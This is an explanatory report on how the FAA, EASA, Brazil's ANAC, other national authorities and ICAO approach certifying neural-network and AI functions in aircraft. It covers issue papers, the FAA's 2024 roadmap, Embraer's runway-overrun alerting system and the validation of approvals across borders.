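As of December 2026, there is no public report of a certified neural-network function on a commercial transport aircraft. A minor approval could have gone unnoticed, but large manufacturers still describe comparable systems as research. Airbus demonstrated its own camera-based landing aid in June 2026, and Mobility Engineering's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) described the technology as "far from commercial certification". Approval of PilotEye would set an important precedent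 for light aircraft, but it would not give airliner manufacturers an accepted way to certify a neural network at level A or B.

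## What does the United States require?

As of December 2026, the FAA appears to have published no regulation, policy statement or advisory circular specifically on AI in aircraft. An advisory circular is the FAA's usual way of publishing an acceptable means of compliance. AI must meet the same general rules as any other equipment, and the applicant for each project agrees with the FAA on how to show that it does. The FAA's 2024 roadmap, which has no legal force, describes how the agency hopes to develop general guidance from these projects.

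### The general rules

Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR) sets the general rule that equipment on large aeroplanes must work as intended and that more severe failures must be less likely. Since a 2024 revision, it has also stated that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A landing system that relied on one camera and one neural network would have difficulty complying if a wrong position estimate could crash the aircraft.

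Applying this rule to a trained network takes some interpretation. FAA guidance distinguishes failures, such as a broken sensor, from errors, such as a programmer's mistake. If a network runs as built and still misses a truck, nothing has broken and there may be no identifiable mistake. The applicant and the FAA have to agree whether such misses count towards the probability target or rigorous development is enough to control them.

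Section 25.1302, in force since 2013, is the closest US law comes to a duty to explain. Like the European specification of the same number, which it largely matches, it requires equipment to give the crew the information they need for their tasks, with suitable clarity and precision, and in a form they can use as quickly as the task demands. For example, the crew must be able to tell what a runway alert means and what to do, but the display need not show why the network raised the alert. The FAA has no counterpart to EASA's explainability objectives.

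Human control depends mostly on operating rules that predate AI. The pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft (14 CFR 91.3), and airliners in scheduled service need at least two pilots (14 CFR 121.385). The FAA wants applicants to treat how people work with AI as an ordinary human-factors question, unless AI creates a risk that other automation does not.

### How an issue paper settles the method

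The best-documented US project is a cockpit function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It uses a small neural network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins deliberately chose a function at design assurance level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the process. Collins first sent the FAA a paper on the network's design, operational design domain, training data and test results. They then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for types of equipment. The issue paper settles the method of compliance but is not an approval of the finished product.

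Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the function was not new and that the company wanted to test the certification route. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that this took more than a year of work with the FAA.

Apart from its low risk, the Collins project was easy because the network imitates an existing calculation, so engineers can compute the right answer for as many simulated flights as they like. If they compared the network with the calculation on three million random simulated flights and found no unacceptable error, they would have 95 per cent confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one in a million flights of that kind. No calculation can supply the right answers for a runway camera, so the camera's developer would learn little from the Collins project about obtaining trustworthy test data.

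The next applicant may not be able to read the agreement. The FAA publishes special conditions, but it normally keeps issue papers private because they contain proprietary information.

### The 2024 roadmap

The FAA began work on its roadmap after an advisory committee asked for one in 2022. The agency's chief AI adviser, Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, acknowledged that EASA's earlier work had helped to shape it. The roadmap has seven principles:

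| Principle | What it means for an applicant |
|---|---|
| Work within the aviation ecosystem | Existing rules and methods apply unless they prove inadequate |
| Focus on safety | The FAA considers risks to flight, not wider effects on society |
| Avoid personification | The designer is accountable for what the system does |
| Separate learned from learning AI | Evidence gathered before use can support a fixed model, but not one that keeps changing |
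| Take an incremental approach | Individual projects come first and general guidance later |
| Use the safety continuum | Experimental aircraft, small drones and functions with minor effects are the place to start |
| Use industry standards | Consensus standards can serve as means of compliance where they suit aviation |

The "safety continuum" is the FAA's term for the fact that society accepts more risk in some kinds of flying than in others.

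Under the fourth principle, a developer may collect data in service and retrain a model, but each new version needs its own safety evidence, which limits how often the developer can issue updates. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby told the same industry panel that regulators and companies should find a way to update models periodically without full recertification. The FAA agrees that the evidence for a revision should be proportionate, but has not specified how much would be enough.

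In 2024 the FAA estimated that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. It expected learning AI to remain in early research for more than three years.

The roadmap excludes the ethical use of AI because, according to Pham's slides, the FAA "only has authority to regulate safety". However, some ethical problems are also safety problems. The FAA gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than others. Suppose it detects 97 per cent of medical problems in nine-tenths of pilots but only 77 per cent in the rest. The average is 95 per cent, which might meet a simple requirement, but the system misses almost eight times as many problems per pilot in the smaller group. The FAA would require the designer to show that the system works for all pilots.

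Unfair grading of trainee pilots harms the trainees without necessarily making flying less safe. EASA's ethics-based assessment would cover it, but in the United States the trainees would have to rely on general discrimination law.

### What the FAA wants when nobody can explain the design

Conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and the FAA accepts that this assumption is hard to apply to AI. But its roadmap treats explainability as a research topic, not something applicants must provide. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, a document from around 2021 on air traffic systems, had already identified explainability as a gap in existing software practice.

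The FAA's approach has two steps. It treats the trained model as a mathematical function and judges it by its outputs, then treats the program that runs the model as ordinary software. For the first step, the FAA and NASA have been studying a framework called Overarching Properties, under which an applicant argues that a system has three properties:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly describe what people want the system to do.
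- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements in the conditions it will foreseeably encounter.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the requirements did not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The FAA considers innocuity the hardest of these to show for AI. An unwanted behavior, such as a runway camera's reliance on yellow paint, may be spread across thousands of weights, and tests will reveal it only if someone thinks to run the right ones. An applicant may therefore need explanation methods to argue for innocuity, even though the FAA doesn't ask for explanations as such.

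In a study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE apply the framework to a system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. They build the safety case from explicit premises, which a reviewer can challenge one by one. The study addresses level A, which EASA's current guidance excludes and the draft joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 does not cover. However, the safety case depends on its premises being true. One premise might be that the training images represent every runway the aircraft will use, and Daedalean's results on unfamiliar runways show how easily that could be wrong.

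*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a broader FAA-sponsored project, was published a month earlier, in June 2026. It covers work from September 2021 to September 2024, so even its newest evidence was almost two years old by then. The researchers assessed existing verification and validation methods and two ways of limiting harm in service. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the AI's behaviour and hands over to a simpler system if necessary. Contingency management covers what the aircraft does after something goes wrong, such as diverting to another airport.

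The researchers concluded that assurance and certification methods need significant advances before AI can safely enter critical systems. They recommended new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. Their conclusion is compatible with the FAA's view that its regulations are adequate, because the agency accepts that the methods for showing compliance are inadequate. But it suggests that adapting those methods will take more than small changes.

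The roadmap raises the question of why an aircraft with run-time assurance shouldn't use its backup system all the time, if the backup can guarantee safety. The usual answer is that the backup is safe but less useful. For example, a landing system's backup might only make the aircraft climb away, so the aircraft couldn't land using the backup alone. The monitor must also hand over control early enough, because the backup can't guarantee safety once the aircraft is too low and slow to climb away.

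### Which promised documents have appeared?

The FAA described its roadmap as a living document, but no later version has appeared publicly. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that the roadmap cites as its national context. The table compares the main items in the roadmap's timetable with what is publicly known about them.

| Planned item | Roadmap date | Public status, December 2026 |
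|---|---|---|
| Policy statement asking applicants to disclose AI early | Draft by end of 2024 | No published version known |
| Policy memo listing points to settle in an issue paper | Draft by end of 2024 | No published version known |
| Training on AI risks for FAA staff and designees | Third quarter of 2025 | Completion not reported |
| Position papers on particular uses of AI | First quarter of 2026 | None known |
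| Advisory circulars | No date | None known |

The FAA may have shared drafts privately with applicants, which would technically meet the first two dates. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. The missing position papers matter most, because they were supposed to turn the lessons of several issue papers into policy that other companies could use.

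### Flexibility against predictability

The FAA argues, reasonably, for working project by project because AI systems vary too much for one guideline to specify the evidence for all of them. For example, a rule based on the Collins network might require comparison with a reference calculation, which the developer of the runway camera could never provide. Wes Ryan, a Northrop Grumman engineer who spent 20 years certifying technology at the FAA, told the industry panel that the agency wants companies to help teach it through such projects.

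Applicants must collect data and train a model before they can be sure what the FAA will accept. If the FAA then finds a gap in the data, they may have to repeat much of the work. The FAA acknowledges that this uncertainty keeps products off the market. Bezzecchi and colleagues ask both the FAA and EASA to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI so that applicants know what to expect.

The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body that represents manufacturers, mostly supports the FAA's approach. Its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, released in January 2026, call for an early focus on lower-risk uses, separate treatment of learned and learning AI, and new rules only where there are real gaps. They also treat bias and discrimination as outside aviation regulators' remit.

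The association wants regulators to evaluate AI by its role in the whole system and not to regulate the model itself. These principles are hard to apply because nobody could calculate how much protection the rest of the system has to provide without figures for the model's precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in its inputs. The FAA has told applicants to expect requirements for these properties.

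The association also argues that AI should not face higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. That is fair for safety targets, but AI may need different evidence to show that it meets them. Code coverage, for example, is useful evidence for conventional software but not for a neural network.

Congress is considering a bill that could make the process more predictable. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026), which four members introduced in February, does not mention AI, but several of its provisions would affect AI projects:

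- The FAA would have to set criteria for when a question needs an issue paper.
- It would have to publish expected timelines, including for its responses to issue papers, and report to Congress each year on whether it had met them.
- It would have to convert "stable" issue papers on means of compliance into published policy or advisory circulars.

In August 2026, Congress was still considering the bill, which had support from both parties in both houses (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). Its main purpose is to speed up the certification of new aircraft such as electric air taxis. An AI developer would gain less from it than the list suggests, because the FAA could reasonably say that no AI method is stable yet, and applicants could not go to court if the agency missed a timeline.

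The FAA is already making a similar change for older technologies. In June 2026 it proposed adding frequently used approvals to the general standards for large aeroplanes (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). AI requirements could eventually be added in the same way, but only after the FAA has applied them to enough projects.

Political pressure is mostly for faster approvals. In October the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, criticised lengthy approvals and pointed to foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). Faster decisions would help applicants, but a company rejected quickly would still have to guess what the regulator would have accepted.

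Project-by-project agreements are reasonable for the first few systems, when neither side knows what good evidence looks like. They become harder to defend if each new applicant has to start from scratch. The FAA could publish a summary of the Collins agreement, without trade secrets, long before it is ready to write an advisory circular. But publishing expectations would not guarantee quick approvals. EASA has published far more detail than the FAA, yet as of September 2026 it had not named any approved airborne AI system.

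### The government's own use of AI

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), the FAA's parent department, issued an AI policy dated 26 August. It governs how the department's staff use AI and expressly excludes AI that regulated companies develop or use, so it places no duties on airlines or manufacturers. The published text has a placeholder, "July XX", for its effective date.

The policy requires human oversight at every stage, from design to disposal. If staff use AI for a document that records a final decision, a qualified employee must review and validate the results. This could soon matter for certification. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in November that the agency was exploring AI to help certify new kinds of aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). If a manufacturer uses a language model to draft a safety assessment and the FAA uses a similar model to check it, both models could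 miss the same gap.

Under the policy, the department deletes prompts to generative AI and the resulting outputs after seven days unless staff transfer them to official records. Certification staff should save any exchange that influenced a finding, because an investigator may want to know years later how the FAA reached it.

The FAA also uses AI in air traffic management, where it is both operator and overseer. Its new planning system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), predicts traffic from airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, then suggests routes and departure times. In June 2026 the FAA awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence, which makes the Flyways tool that Alaska Airlines adopted, according to the agency's announcement, *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026). The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories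 (SMART)* says that operations start in autumn 2026 and that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

On 13 October, 23 Democratic members of the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART. They worried that it might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Johnsson 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). From the FAA's description, a wrong forecast seems more likely than invented information. If SMART predicted 40 flights in a sector that can handle 45, and 55 arrived, controllers would have to delay or reroute aircraft already in the air. They have procedures for this, but their workload would rise when they had the least room for error.

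The lawmakers have a stronger case for an outside review. One part of the FAA runs air traffic control and another oversees its safety, but both report to the same administrator, who has publicly promoted SMART. The department's AI policy also lets the FAA approve its own uses of AI. The 2024 roadmap doesn't apply, because it excludes AI that makes the use of airspace more efficient. The Government Accountability Office could examine how the FAA assessed the risks and recommend changes, but it can't make the FAA suspend the system.

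## How do other countries differ, and will one approval count in another?

Outside the EU and the United States, aviation authorities mostly apply their general rules to AI. The main known exception is Brazil, which wrote a special condition for a neural network in an Embraer aircraft. As of December 2026, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for aviation, had announced no standard for certifying AI, so although an approval in one country helps an applicant elsewhere, another authority may review the AI again.

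### Brazil's special condition

On 29 December 2025, Brazil's National Civil Aviation Agency, ANAC, announced the special condition along with its approval of Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System. The system warns pilots if the aircraft may be unable to stop on the runway. ANAC classes it as AI Level 1 because it only gives warnings and cannot operate the brakes. Its neural networks are "frozen", so they do not learn in service.

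In its simplest form, the distance an aircraft needs to stop is

d = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a is how quickly it slows down. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft that slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 1,225 metres. If a wet runway reduces that rate to 1.5, it needs 1,633 metres. With 1,500 metres of runway left, the system should warn the crew only in the second case.

ANAC says the networks calculate quickly and accurately with little memory and processing. This suggests that they approximate a slower calculation, as Collins's altitude adviser does, although ANAC does not confirm it. If they do, Brazil's approval would be a weaker precedent for camera systems, because their developers have no such calculation to compare them with.

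It is still the clearest public report of an authority approving a neural network on board an aircraft. ANAC did not name the aircraft model, and Embraer builds both airliners and business jets, so it is unclear whether the network is in airline service.

ANAC calls the condition a regulatory framework, but special conditions are usually narrower. In an unrelated Embraer case, ANAC staff proposed skipping public consultation because the condition concerned one company and left the general rules unchanged. But ANAC can reuse a condition. Its *Special Condition for Protection of Critical Systems* (2024) applies to a cargo conversion of one Embraer jet and to any other aircraft for which the agency decides to require it.

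The announcement does not describe what Embraer had to explain or who checked its evidence. Brazil's general rule for large aeroplanes, RBAC 25, adopts the American one, so the usual requirements on crew information and failures apply to AI too.

### The United Kingdom

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has an AI strategy but appears to have no binding AI-specific requirements. It published the strategy in November 2024 to support innovation while staying aligned with global standards (UK CAA, 2024). Its chair later wrote to three ministers that existing outcome-based rules apply to AI and that initial guidance would follow in early 2027 (UK CAA, *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation*, 2026). The authority is also looking for gaps and overlaps in those rules.

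The strategy is based on five non-binding principles, which the UK CAA illustrates with short examples. Airlines should have a clear process for querying AI-generated safety recommendations, and airports should define who oversees their AI systems. The airline example gives explanations a practical purpose, but does not specify what an airline should receive or how soon.

The UK's binding aviation rules largely come from EU law. When the UK left the EU's aviation system at the end of 2020, it kept the regulations then in force, including those on design approval, flight crews and changes to air traffic services. It now amends its own versions, and the EU's AI Act does not alter them. Once the EU adopts its planned AI rules for aviation, the UK will have to decide whether to follow them, but British manufacturers that want to sell in the EU will have to meet them either way.

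### Canada

Transport Canada appears to have published no AI-specific requirements for aircraft as of December 2026. Its binding standard for large aeroplanes, Chapter 525 of the Airworthiness Manual, closely follows the American rules.

Some of Transport Canada's general guidance is useful for AI. In July, it issued advisory circular 525-022 on testing how aircraft systems work together (Transport Canada, 2026). The circular recommends looking for unintended behaviour by testing the whole aircraft, the connections between systems and individual systems. The methods include planned scenarios, targeted tests and unscripted tests by experts. To test a diversion adviser, an expert might change the destination while it is loading new weather data, to see whether it combines the old route with the new forecast.

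Such tests can reveal faulty connections between systems but are less likely to find an unwanted behaviour spread across a network's weights. The circular is also only advice. According to Transport Canada's *Advisory Circulars*, these documents help people comply with existing regulations.

### China, Singapore and South Korea

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) certifies airliners under a binding standard, CCAR-25, and can add special conditions. China's submissions to ICAO do not show whether the CAAC has separate criteria for trained models, so it is unclear what the CAAC requires for explaining and auditing them.

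In October 2023 the CAAC certified the EH216-S, a small passenger aircraft with no pilot on board, under special conditions written for it. The aircraft flies preset routes while staff supervise it from the ground. The certification is weak evidence of how the CAAC would treat a neural network, but it shows that the agency doesn't always require a pilot on board a passenger aircraft.

China also supported an early international approach to AI. With Canada and South Korea, it co-sponsored a paper that Singapore presented to ICAO, *Responsible and Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in International Civil Aviation* (2025). Thailand was a co-author. The five countries warned about automation that relies on "probabilistic or opaque logic" and proposed that ICAO study current uses, then draft guidance that could include limits on where AI may be used. The paper places no duties on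 applicants in these countries. In Singapore, AI equipment must meet the ordinary rules under the Air Navigation Act.

South Korea also has a binding general law on AI, in force since 22 January 2026. The law covers "high-impact" AI, including systems important to the operation of transport. The definition refers to a transport safety law that includes aircraft, so an AI system that helps fly an airliner could qualify. The company responsible must have a plan for explaining the system's results, their main criteria and the training data, as far as this is technically feasible. It must also provide human supervision and keep records of its safety measures. It is not yet clear how these duties will fit with aircraft certification.

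### What ICAO can require

ICAO sets standards in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. A state must apply each standard or tell ICAO how its practice differs. ICAO does not certify aircraft and cannot fine a state. It checks compliance mainly by auditing how states oversee safety.

Under Article 33 of the convention, states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. This lets a US-registered airliner land in Paris, but a French airline can register the same model in France only if the design has European approval.

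The convention and its annexes assume human crews and controllers. Article 32 requires pilots on international flights to hold licences, and the annexes give the pilot in command the final decision on operating the aircraft. Only people could do these jobs when states drafted the treaty. Licensing also gives the state a person it can test for skill and health and hold accountable for decisions. ICAO has no licence for AI-based systems, and even its newer standards for remotely piloted aircraft require a licensed remote pilot.

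A Level 1 adviser fits this framework easily because the crew still makes the decisions. A Level 3B cargo aircraft would not, because Article 8 requires an aircraft without a pilot to have special permission from each state it flies over.

### What the 2025 Assembly decided

ICAO's Assembly, in which all member states can vote, met in Montréal from 23 September to 3 October 2025. Several states wanted ICAO to lead on AI. Saudi Arabia proposed that ICAO's governing Council adopt principles for the organisation's own use of AI, including human control, explainability and accountability.

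ICAO records that some states considered a regulatory framework premature and wanted a strategic vision first. The Assembly's Executive Committee urged caution about being "overly prescriptive at this early stage" and left the next steps to the Council, if they were needed and extra funding was available. It also chose not to name specific technologies in its resolution on innovation, so the text would not soon need changing. Meanwhile, ICAO's staff were starting a study of how AI might develop in aviation.

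The Assembly went further on aviation security, endorsing an AI task force that would emphasise standardised certification and ways of measuring performance (AeroMorning, *ICAO enhances global aviation safety and security framework*, 2025). That work could affect baggage scanners, but it does not create a method for certifying cockpit systems.

Little seems to have changed since. In July 2026, ICAO's *Review Outcomes of 42nd Session of the Assembly* (2026) repeated the committee's caution and reported no new standard. ICAO has scheduled a symposium on AI in aviation for 2027.

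Any proposal to replace people will meet opposition. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, told the Assembly that technology should enhance human capabilities, "never replacing them". That position is compatible with a tool that predicts climb rates, but not with one that takes over a controller's job.

### The requirements side by side

The table describes the position in December 2026.

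| Jurisdiction | Legal status | Explanation | Audit | Human control | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General rules bind; AI texts are guidance or proposals | Detailed objectives, binding only through a special condition | EASA audits the organisation and samples its evidence | Two pilots in airliners; AI Levels grade the user's authority | Excluded from the current proposal |
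| US | General rules bind; AI methods agreed for each project | No AI-specific duty; crews must receive the information they need | FAA staff and authorised company employees | Two pilots in airliners; AI treated as a tool | A research topic |
| UK | General rules bind; AI guidance due in early 2027 | A non-binding principle, plus general rules on crew information | CAA, under rules inherited from the EU | General crew rules; a non-binding principle of defined oversight roles | General rules on design changes |
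| China | General rules bind; AI-specific criteria unclear | Unclear for trained models | CAAC certifies the design; AI evidence unclear | General crew rules; ground supervision accepted for one pilotless aircraft | General rules on design changes |
| Canada | General rules bind; no AI-specific aviation text known | General rules on crew information | Transport Canada and its delegates | General crew rules | General rules on design changes |
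| Brazil | General rules bind, with a special condition for one Embraer system | General rules on crew information; AI terms not announced | ANAC approves the design; AI terms not announced | The Embraer system only gives warnings | The Embraer networks are frozen |

Some of these differences are only in vocabulary. ANAC's "frozen" network is what the FAA calls "learned" AI. The CAA's "outcome-based" rules and the FAA's "performance-based" ones both specify what a system must achieve and let the applicant propose how to show that it does. EASA's "teammate" and the FAA's "tool" could refer to the same equipment.

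Regulators can also use the same term for different requirements. ANAC uses EASA's term "Level 1", but its announcement doesn't show whether Embraer had to meet EASA's explainability objectives. An applicant who sees the same label in two countries should still compare the evidence behind it.

The largest substantive difference is that EASA asks for explanations as separate evidence, while the FAA asks for them only as far as crews need information or the safety case depends on them. EASA also requests an ethics-based assessment and publishes more of its expectations.

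### How an approval crosses a border

The authority in the manufacturer's country normally certifies a design first. An authority elsewhere then validates the design by deciding whether it also meets that authority's own requirements. Bilateral agreements specify which findings the second authority will accept and which it may examine for itself. The agreement between the EU and the United States has been in force since 2011.

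Regulators can act quickly on routine matters. For example, the FAA (2025) proposed an airworthiness directive for an Embraer business jet that incorporated ANAC's instructions for replacing a bolt and washer. The FAA still had to propose its own directive and invite comments, but it did not have to redo the engineering work.

Under the EU–US procedures, the second authority can accept a familiar change with little or no technical review, but may examine novel features, special conditions and areas where EU and US rules differ. A neural network could be examined on all three grounds. The two authorities also generally accept each other's approvals of standard equipment, such as radios, without issuing their own. An avionics unit containing a small network might be accepted this way, but its installation in an aircraft would still need approval.

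An agreement doesn't guarantee quick approval. China and the EU have had one since 2020, and the CAAC certified the C919 airliner in 2022, but in 2025 EASA's director said European approval would take another three to six years. The C919 is a conventional airliner, so AI didn't cause the delay.

Operating rules can also limit what an approved design may do. ANAC describes an Embraer case in which EASA approved a type of operation first because Brazil's operating rules prohibited it. Embraer later asked ANAC to approve the aircraft for that operation so that airlines could perform it in countries that rely on Brazilian documents but have no such ban. Similarly, an authority could approve an AI system's design without allowing airlines to use every function.

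Authorities have disagreed about human control even when reviewing the same aircraft. When the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service, EASA and Transport Canada let crews pull a circuit breaker to stop a false stall warning from shaking the control column. The FAA did not include this step in its procedure. The authorities differed on whether disabling the warning would help pilots concentrate or create a new risk.

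### Taking a Level 1B adviser from the FAA to EASA

Suppose the FAA has approved an airliner with the diversion adviser described earlier, which recommends an airport and leaves the decision to the crew. The manufacturer now asks EASA to validate the aircraft. EASA has written some of its Issue 02 objectives into a special condition. The table shows what EASA might ask for, though the list would depend on the project.

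| Evidence | Likely to be in the US file? | What EASA might still ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, unambiguous display | Yes, under section 25.1302 | Little, if the tests covered the same display and tasks |
| Needs of engineers, authorities and investigators (EXP-01 to EXP-03) | Probably not in this form | A list of these people, their needs and the method chosen for each |
| Relevance and detail (EXP-12 and EXP-13) | Partly | Evidence that pilots can use the reasons to judge a recommendation, including when time is short |
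| Validity (EXP-17) | Probably not | Tests showing that the displayed reasons affected the ranking |
| Response to wrong advice | Only if the safety case relies on it | Simulator trials with deliberately wrong recommendations |
| Limits and warnings (EXP-18 and EXP-19) | Partly | Training and procedures for use outside the ODD or at low confidence |
| Records (EXP-09) | Partly | Proof that an investigator can reconstruct the advice and the crew's response |
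| Over-reliance and loss of skill | Partly, as human-factors questions | An assessment of long-term effects on pilots |

EASA could accept the American test data and ask the manufacturer to analyse it differently, rather than repeat every test. For example, if the simulator recorded which reasons crews read before each decision, the manufacturer might be able to show relevance without another trial.

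Situations missing from a trial are harder to fix. Suppose 24 crews each spent four hours in the simulator and received only good recommendations. No analysis of those 96 hours could show how often crews would reject a bad one. Adding two ten-minute scenarios with wrong recommendations for each crew would have taken eight more hours in total, while repeating the whole trial would take another 96 hours. A manufacturer that plans to sell in both markets should therefore agree on the trial with both authorities before it starts.

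If EASA decides that an error by the adviser could be severe enough to require level A or B for the AI component, its current guidance excludes the component, and better explanations will not change that. Later versions would also need approval from both the FAA and EASA. If the FAA approves a retrained model in March and EASA approves it in September, airlines will fly two versions for six months, and the manufacturer will have to support both.

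A Level 1B system would at least avoid EASA's more demanding Level 2B objectives on teaming.

### Harmonise early or let approaches compete?

One reason to harmonise early is to reduce the work of agreeing on approvals. Six authorities form 15 pairs, and the two authorities in each pair may have to agree on which of each other's AI findings they will accept. With a common method, each authority would need to adopt only one text. This would save less work in practice because many countries follow EASA or the FAA, but those with few AI specialists of their own would benefit most from a shared method. The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 could provide part of that method.

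Air traffic control has another reason to harmonise. Singapore and its partners warned that different practices could make national systems work together less well. If models at two neighbouring control centres predict boundary crossing times three minutes apart for an aircraft flying at eight nautical miles a minute, their predictions of its position differ by 24 nautical miles. Even if the centres use different models, they need at least a common way to exchange predictions and state how uncertain those predictions are.

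EASA puts more weight on how developers build a model, while the FAA wants more evidence about the finished one, and nobody yet knows which approach works better. A worldwide standard adopted now might lock in one approach before there is enough service experience to judge it, and ICAO's members would be slow to change it.

Different methods can also catch different mistakes. Suppose each of two authorities misses 10 per cent of serious design flaws. If their reviews are independent, both will miss about 1 per cent. But if they use the same method, and half the flaws that the first authority misses are invisible to that method, the second will miss all of those and a tenth of the rest. Together they will miss

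0.05 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.055

or 5.5 per cent. A second review with a different method is therefore worth some delay, at least for systems whose failure could be severe. It is harder to justify for an adviser with minor safety effects.

Authorities could standardise terms and records now and leave the choice of test methods open. They could agree on how to describe a model's operating limits, what training history to keep and how to report errors. An applicant could then submit the same records to every authority, even if each analysed them differently. EASA has recommended a similar approach to Asia-Pacific authorities, with common questions and terminology rather than a single regulatory model.

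Brazil and the United States could test this approach using two existing documents, ANAC's special condition for Embraer's networks and the FAA's issue paper for Collins's. If the companies agreed to share the technical terms, the two authorities could compare what evidence each had accepted as sufficient for a small, fixed network. The comparison would give ICAO's members something practical to discuss before they try to write a standard.
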